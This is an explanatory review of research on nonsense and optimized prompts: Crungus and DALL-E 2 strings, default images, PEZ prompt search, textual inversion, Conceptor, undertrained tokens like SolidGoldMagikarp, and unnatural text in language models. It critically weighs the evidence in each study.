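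The consonant string "wtxmtb" also had a perfect score. Fraser says it is probably an accident of the tokeniser and that one such hit in 50 is to be expected. At that rate, chance would produce four hits among 200 words, so it could also explain the three he found.

The higher average for the whole group is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a few words, but it's unclear whether the sounds caused it. Fraser says the only systematic difference between the 200 words and the random pronounceable ones is the meaningful sound clusters in the 200. But the 200 words are probably also longer, which would give them more room for pieces of real words. They have five to nine letters, while the patterns he gives for the random words, such as consonant–vowel–consonant, have only three to five.

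Many of the endings are ordinary word parts with their own meaning. "-ling" makes a noun for something small or young, and "-us" ends many scientific names. These two endings had two of the highest averages, at 0.452 and 0.445. Fraser calls "-ix" arguably the strongest cluster because it recalls Asterix, but words ending in "-ix" had the lowest average of the eight endings, at 0.295.

Stable Diffusion receives spelling, not sound, so pieces shared with real words could account for the whole difference. An experiment could separate the effects of spelling and sound by respelling the words without changing how they sound, for example by changing "crashax" to "krashacks". If sound patterns matter beyond the letters used, the respelled words should be about as consistent as the originals. Testing random strings with the same lengths as the built words would show how much length matters.

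The same version of CLIP both encodes the prompts and compares the pictures, which further complicates the results. Fraser acknowledges that he had no human judges and tested only one family of models. Using an image model trained without text, such as DINOv3, to compare the existing pictures would show whether the groups still differ when CLIP plays no part in the comparison. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also dates from 2022, so even a firm result might not apply to newer generators.

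### Crungus

The idea for the experiment came from "Crungus", a nonsense word that attracted attention online in 2022. Fraser writes that the word produced the same distinctive creature across seeds and image generators, and that no picture of a Crungus existed before. He cites no source for this history, and nobody can easily rule out that the word appeared somewhere in billions of captions.

He suggests that "cr-" brings in words like "crush", "-ung-" words like "fungus" and "dungeon", and "-us" the Latin names of living things. This is plausible, but he found the pattern after people had seen the creature, which is also the weakness of the match between "apoploe" and the names of bird families.

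"Crungus" was one of the four known words in Fraser's experiment, along with "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom". The published mean, median and spread for this group imply individual scores of 5, 8, 14 and 16 out of 16. "Mushroom" scored 16, so "Crungus" scored at most 14, which means at least two of its 16 pictures were closer to another string's picture than to any other Crungus. The pictures could still show a recognisable creature, since "goblin" was one of the strings they were compared with, but even this best-known example didn't meet the standard by which Fraser selected his three words.

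### Pictures of two things at once

The evidence that Stable Diffusion can draw mixtures of two things also relies on CLIP to evaluate the images. Matsuhira and colleagues reported 62% for equal mixtures of two nouns, but this figure comes from only 116 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 71%.

To decide whether a picture showed a spider, for example, they checked whether its CLIP similarity to the word "spider" was above 0.15. They chose this threshold because it best separated pictures with the right label from pictures with a random one. Some pictures will pass by accident, but even if every apparent blend from the most unequal mixtures was a mistake, the result for equal mixtures would still be more than twice as high.

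The researchers tried several ways of feeding the output of their pronunciation-based encoder to Stable Diffusion, using 242 nonsense words. The method with the highest rate of apparent blends, 71%, also produced very abstract pictures. The researchers suspect that accidental passes inflated this rate, because CLIP can match an abstract picture to many different things.

### Default images

A nonsense word might also give consistent pictures because the generator has a small stock of images that it produces for almost anything unfamiliar. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for such images in Midjourney, a commercial generator. They used 130 prompts, including invented names, corrupted words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog.

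Two of the researchers grouped the 520 pictures by eye and found ten kinds that recurred across unrelated prompts. One was a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Birds were a common motif overall, as were clouds, trees and flowers.

If DALL-E 2 had tended to draw birds for any unfamiliar prompt, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would have produced them reliably without having any special connection to birds. That tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other nonsense strings produced fish, food and buildings. But birds may have been one of several defaults, and nobody measured how often nonsense strings in general produced them.

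The ten Midjourney images also depended heavily on the seed, which the researchers kept the same for all 130 prompts. When they changed it, the same prompt gave different pictures that shared only some motifs. A nonsense word that gives the same subject across many seeds therefore has a more consistent effect than most of these prompts had, unless the subject is a common motif.

Simonen and colleagues then searched 757,728 pictures that Midjourney had made from its users' short prompts. They grouped pictures with similar CLIP embeddings and discarded any group whose prompts shared a word or were close in meaning. This left 4,715 groups, containing just under 5% of the pictures. None of the ten images from the first experiment turned up, which the researchers attributed to random seeds. Half of the groups had no more than five pictures. In a collection this large, some unrelated prompts will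 give similar pictures by coincidence, so the groups are best treated as candidates, as the researchers do.

Experiments that compare many strings help guard against mistaking default images for a string's meaning. If 30 strings all produce the same default portrait, each portrait's nearest neighbour will often come from a different string, and Purity@1 will be low. Default images can't easily explain Fraser's high scores. They also can't explain why sharp and round words gave different pictures in 2023, since a default would be the same for both. They could still explain a report that one string gives similar pictures if the report doesn't say what other strings give.

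### Image generators of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a counted test of nonsense words on the image generators of 2025 and 2026. Fraser's experiment appeared in 2026 but used a model from 2022, and the Midjourney study covered only versions before version 7, which came out in April 2025.

Older results may not apply to newer generators, many of which no longer rely on CLIP to process the prompt. *Follow the Flow* (2025) lists the language model T5-XXL as the main text encoder of the FLUX generators, and another language model, Gemma, as the encoder of SANA. It studies how information moves between tokens in these systems, but it leaves out prompts with misspellings or rare words.

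The nearest thing to evidence comes from DeepFloyd IF, a 2023 image generator that also uses T5. In an additional test by Alper and Averbuch-Elor, its pictures gave an AUC of 0.63 for distinguishing sharp from round words, compared with 0.74 for Stable Diffusion. The effect of letters on pictures therefore doesn't require CLIP as the text encoder, although CLIP still scored the pictures. The comparison between the two generators is less reliable because the researchers made 50 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion but only one with DeepFloyd IF, which makes DeepFloyd IF's scores noisier.

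Researchers could also repeat the original procedure of copying garbled writing out of pictures. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 still produced such writing for prompts like "A newspaper reporting news". The paper doesn't report using the writing as new prompts.

Commercial services would be harder to test because, as Simonen and colleagues note, some rewrite prompts before generating a picture and so might replace a nonsense word with ordinary English. Researchers can avoid this by running a generator on their own computers, which also lets them fix the seeds and examine the text embeddings.

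## Searching by computer for text that produces a chosen image

Daras and Dimakis looked for strings by hand, but researchers who can run a text encoder on their own computers can automate the search. A program can start from a picture and search for text that makes an image generator draw something similar. This is the text counterpart of gradient ascent on an image, but it needs an extra step because text comes in separate tokens.

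### Why a small step doesn't reach a new token

A text encoder starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. We can treat the embedding as a point in space and calculate which way to move it to improve the result. But CLIP has only about 50,000 tokens, and almost all the points between their embeddings don't correspond to any text.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, each a point in two dimensions: "fish" at (0, 0), "boat" at (2, 0) and "bird" at (0, 2). The quantity to maximise is $x + 3y$, so "fish" scores 0, "boat" 2 and "bird" 6. The search starts at "fish" with a step size of 0.1. The gradient is (1, 3), so the first step leads to (0.1, 0.3), which isn't a token. If we round this to the nearest token, we are back at "fish", and the same happens at every later step.

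We could instead let the point move freely and round it to the nearest token only at the end. But a real network's score isn't a simple sum, and the point with the highest score may be far from every token. If that point were (1.2, 0.9), the nearest token would be "boat", but the search would never have tested "boat".

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, combine the two approaches in an algorithm called PEZ. It keeps a continuous point for each place in the prompt but always calculates the gradient at a real token:

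1. Copy the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens to use as the starting points.
2. Find the token nearest to each point.
3. Calculate the loss and its gradient for the prompt made of those tokens.
4. Use that gradient to move the continuous points, not the tokens.
5. Repeat from the second step, and return the nearest tokens at the end.

In the toy vocabulary, the small steps now add up:

| Step | Continuous point | Nearest token |
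|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | fish |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | fish |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.6) | fish |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.9) | fish |
| 4 | (0.4, 1.2) | bird |

The idea comes from training networks whose weights can take only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of each weight also helps.

To find a prompt for a target image $x$, Wen and colleagues minimise

$$L(P) = 1 - \cos\big(f(P),\, g(x)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's text and image encoders and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The search doesn't involve the image generator, which would make each step much slower. It takes 3,000 steps, and the finished prompt then goes to Stable Diffusion, which in the version they used has the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the search.

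### How well the prompts reproduce a picture

Wen and colleagues tested 100 images from each of four collections. They measured how similar the new pictures were to the targets using a larger CLIP model than the one used in the search, though the two models may share some faults.

| Method | Tokens | Web images | Everyday photographs | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
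| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Rounding after every step | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Continuous points, never rounded | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

CLIP Interrogator writes a caption with a separate captioning model and adds phrases from a bank of over 100,000. PEZ nearly matched it with about a tenth of the tokens and did better on portraits, for which the bank has few suitable words.

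PEZ outperformed rounding after every step by less than 0.01, so there are other ways to keep the search from getting stuck, such as taking larger steps. However, Wen and colleagues found that methods of this kind can need careful tuning.

The last row is more surprising. Points that can go anywhere should fit the target at least as well as real tokens, but they produced much worse pictures, even though the generator used the same text encoder. The unrestricted search probably found combinations that raise CLIP's similarity score without resembling anything the generator received in training, much as an image search without a regulariser produces speckle. If so, restricting the search to real tokens acts as a regulariser.

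Longer prompts always matched CLIP's embedding of the target image more closely, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated pictures stopped improving. The extra tokens were fitting details of CLIP's score that didn't affect the picture.

PEZ can also search for prompts that improve a language model's answers, and Wen and colleagues used it to test whether such prompts transfer between models. They searched for text that helped GPT-2 Large classify film reviews as positive or negative, then gave the five best prompts to four other models. All four improved, so the prompts relied on something the models share. The largest, OPT-6.7B, went from 59% correct with only a fixed template to 72%, and the other three gained 5 to 11 points.

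### Why the prompts look like gibberish

The prompts mix real words, parts of words and emojis. One prompt, for a picture of a campfire under the stars, contained "milkyway" and "campfire". Another, for an artist's style, included "stargazing", "watercolor" and "internationalwomensday". A prompt for film reviews contained "immature" and "energetic screenplay" among repeated pieces of "Hollywood".

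Much of this is because the loss rewards similarity to the target and gives no credit for grammar, so using one of the eight places for "the" or "of" would do little to improve the score. Fragments of words also look like nonsense when they run together. Adding a small reward for fluent text made the film-review prompts transfer slightly better, but they still weren't sentences.

A prompt found this way shows that a certain text is enough to produce a certain kind of picture, but not that the model uses the text as a word. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $4 \times 10^{37}$ eight-token prompts, so we should expect some of them to fit almost any picture, and a search using gradients can find one quickly. This objection is weaker for the bird string, which Daras and Dimakis found by hand.

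One successful prompt isn't enough to show that its tokens work as a word. If searches from different starting tokens and different photographs of birds kept returning the same tokens, those tokens would probably have a general association with birds. They should also pass Hilton's test of keeping their subject in longer prompts. Wen and colleagues give some examples of this. They put prompts for two artists' styles into English phrases such as "a tiger in the style of", and joined a prompt for painted horses on a beach to one for a sunset in a forest. The pictures combined both elements, but a few chosen examples don't show how often this works.

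### Learning a new word from a few pictures

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduces textual inversion, which adds one new word to a diffusion model's vocabulary instead of searching for existing tokens. The method learns an embedding for the new word from three to five pictures of, say, a particular mug, while keeping all the model's weights fixed.

The program uses a diffusion model's usual training task, with a caption such as "A photo of S\*", where S\* is the new word, but it adjusts only the word's embedding $v$:

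$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, c(v)) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the noisy picture at noise level $t$, $c(v)$ is the encoded caption, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of the noise. The embedding starts as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, such as that of "cat", and training it takes 5,000 steps, or about two hours.

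The generated pictures were about as close to the originals, measured by CLIP similarity, as the originals were to one another. However, CLIP isn't very sensitive to exact shape, and Gal and colleagues say the method often gets precise shapes wrong. When they gave the model people's written descriptions of the same objects, the pictures were poorer likenesses.

The researchers then tested whether the new word worked in longer prompts, such as "A photo of S\* on the moon". Embeddings further from those of real words reproduced the object in more detail, but the rest of the prompt tended to have less effect on the image. Ratings by people, with 600 responses to each question, showed the same pattern.

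A nonsense string that reliably produces the same image can therefore be harder to combine with other words. This may be partly why DALL-E 2's insect string failed in longer prompts, if its embedding was unlike those of ordinary words.

Textual inversion never changes the model's weights, so it also shows that a model can draw an object it has no name for. But the new word is an embedding, not a token, so nobody can type it into another program, and we learn little from it about what existing strings do.

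### Breaking a concept into existing tokens

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, start from a concept that Stable Diffusion can already draw and look for tokens that together have the same effect. Their method, Conceptor, builds an artificial token

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i$$

where each $w_i$ is the embedding of a real token and each weight $\alpha_i$ is zero or more. A small network assigns a weight to every token in the vocabulary, and the method keeps the 50 largest. Training uses 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion drew for the concept, and adjusts the weights so that $w^*$ helps the model remove noise from them.

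To find which tokens matter for a single picture, the program removes them one at a time and draws the picture again with the same seed. If CLIP rates the new picture as almost identical, the program leaves the token out. For one picture of a snake, only "twisted" and "gecko" remained. For "crane", the list included "stork", and reducing the weight of "stork" changed the structure of the machine in the picture, apparently because Stable Diffusion had given the machine some of the bird's shape.

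Changing a weight and observing the effect is better evidence than reading a list of tokens, but it shows only what "stork" contributes to the artificial token. The ordinary prompt "a crane" doesn't contain that token, so the model could produce the same shape from it in another way. As with PEZ, the experiment finds an input that is sufficient to produce the image.

Chefer and colleagues checked whether the same tokens recur by repeating the search with three sets of pictures and different starting weights. Between 72% and 80% of the ten most important tokens were the same in all three. The lists therefore reflect something fairly stable about how the model draws each concept.

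Across 188 concepts, Conceptor's pictures differed from the model's own by an FID of 9.8, and PEZ's by 18.2. Two sets of the model's own pictures differed by 7.1. For "rapper", Conceptor listed names such as Tupac and Drake, while PEZ gave "marin", "prodigy", "sturridge" and "noneeminem". When people were asked which list best described a set of pictures, they chose Conceptor's in 70% of 160 responses, an automatic caption in 27% and PEZ's in 3%. The picture comparison is a little unfair to PEZ, because PEZ has to produce text that someone can type, whereas Conceptor can mix 50 tokens in any proportions.

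A token's effect also depends on the tokens it is combined with. On its own, "link" makes Stable Diffusion draw Link, a video game character. In the mixture for "bridge", it adds a solid span between the two sides. So we can't work out what a piece of a nonsense word does in context by using it on its own as a prompt. More recent tools, such as the one in *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), let researchers alter activations throughout an image generator instead of only its input.

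### Tokens that language models couldn't repeat

Searching for text sometimes exposes a fault in the model's vocabulary. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) set out to apply feature visualisation to language models by searching for prompts that make a chosen next word as likely as possible. To understand the space they were searching, they grouped the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by their embeddings and looked for the token nearest the centre of each group.

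The groups mostly made sense, but the same few strange tokens kept appearing at their centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the opening space is part of each token). These tokens were among the closest to the centre of the whole vocabulary. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". An older GPT-3 model responded to some of these tokens with evasions or insults.

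They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary and gave ChatGPT the few thousand it had trouble with. This left 374 tokens, of which about 241 were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website", and about 133 gave stranger results.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that these tokens had hardly ever appeared in the models' training data. In comments on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the LessWrong forum's copy of their post, readers traced several of the names to r/counting, a Reddit group whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted many thousands of times. Their names were probably common enough in the text used to build the tokeniser to become single tokens, but rare in the filtered text used to train the models.

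In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a general test for such undertrained tokens. If a token never appears in training, its input embedding either stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so a small embedding can be a sign of undertraining. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they compared their measures with the number of times each token had appeared and found a close match. They also tried to make the model produce every token, and it failed on 191 of 49,575. Testing only the 2% that looked most suspicious would have found 175 of them.

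Comparing models that share a tokeniser gives further support for the view that a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's explains undertrained tokens much better than anything about the strings themselves. GPT-2 and GPT-J split text in the same way but learned from different collections, and Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as undertrained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and model learned from the same collection, had only 10 confirmed undertrained tokens, while OLMo, which uses nearly the same tokeniser with other training text, had 178.

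These tokens differ from the nonsense words people gave DALL-E 2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token with almost no learned associations, whereas "apoploe" seems to be made of several tokens that may have strong ones. Both kinds of string can make a model behave strangely, but only one like "apoploe" could get its meaning from real words.

### Whether models find meaning in unnatural text

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for unreadable prompts that make a model continue a text as an ordinary prompt would. They tested 17 models, and also trained one on children's stories with whole words as tokens to make the results easier to read. For a sentence about Bob showing people a picture, the search found a string of unconnected words including "Timothy", "display", "colours" and "puzzle".

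They then removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The final exclamation mark had by far the largest effect, at 14.0 on their scale, followed by "Timothy" at 2.6. In the original sentence, the full stop also had the largest effect, at 17.8, followed by "Bob" at 1.1. Most of the other tokens in both prompts made little difference.

The unreadable prompts also used rarer tokens than ordinary text, and Melamed and colleagues suggest that some of these tokens may be undertrained. The two kinds of prompt produced similar outputs, but simple classifiers could tell them apart from a few of the model's activations. A model can therefore give similar outputs for two texts that it processes differently.

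Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for such text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that two small language models could translate back into the originals. They then gave the garbled text to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked plain-English questions about it.

| Version of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
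|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, with exclamation marks added | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |

The search started from shuffled text, so shuffled text is a good comparison. The finished strings worked much better than shuffled text on models other than those used to find them, so a fault in one model can't explain the difference.

But the strings still contained many words from the original passages. A garbled problem about starfish kept "seastar", "collected", "arms" and the number 14. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original tokens, the method worked much less well. They also found that the original tokens usually had the most influence on the model. The experiment is good evidence that models can recover a message from real words mixed with noise, but much weaker evidence that the noise has a meaning of its own.

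Readable text can also have effects that its meaning doesn't explain. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues had one language model write fluent instructions unrelated to a task, kept those that improved another model's answers and varied them over several rounds. A filter rejected any instruction that contained words from the subject or advice on how to solve the problems. The largest model they tested averaged 73% accuracy on seven sets of questions with these prompts, 68% with prompts that another method wrote for the task, and 60% when asked to think step by step. With the three smaller models, the unrelated prompts did about as well as the best alternatives or slightly worse.

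Batorski and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the particular combination of model, questions and prompt. Their results for the largest model fit this conclusion less well, because a single unrelated prompt did as well across all seven sets of questions as a separate prompt for each set. That prompt may have changed how the model answers in general, which a filter for subject words wouldn't prevent.

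Making searches return fluent text won't necessarily make the results easier to explain. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature and also read naturally. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) instead looks for a one-token label that a language model can use to predict when a feature will be active. The label can then be tested by more than whether it looks sensible, because a wrong label should lead to wrong predictions on new text.
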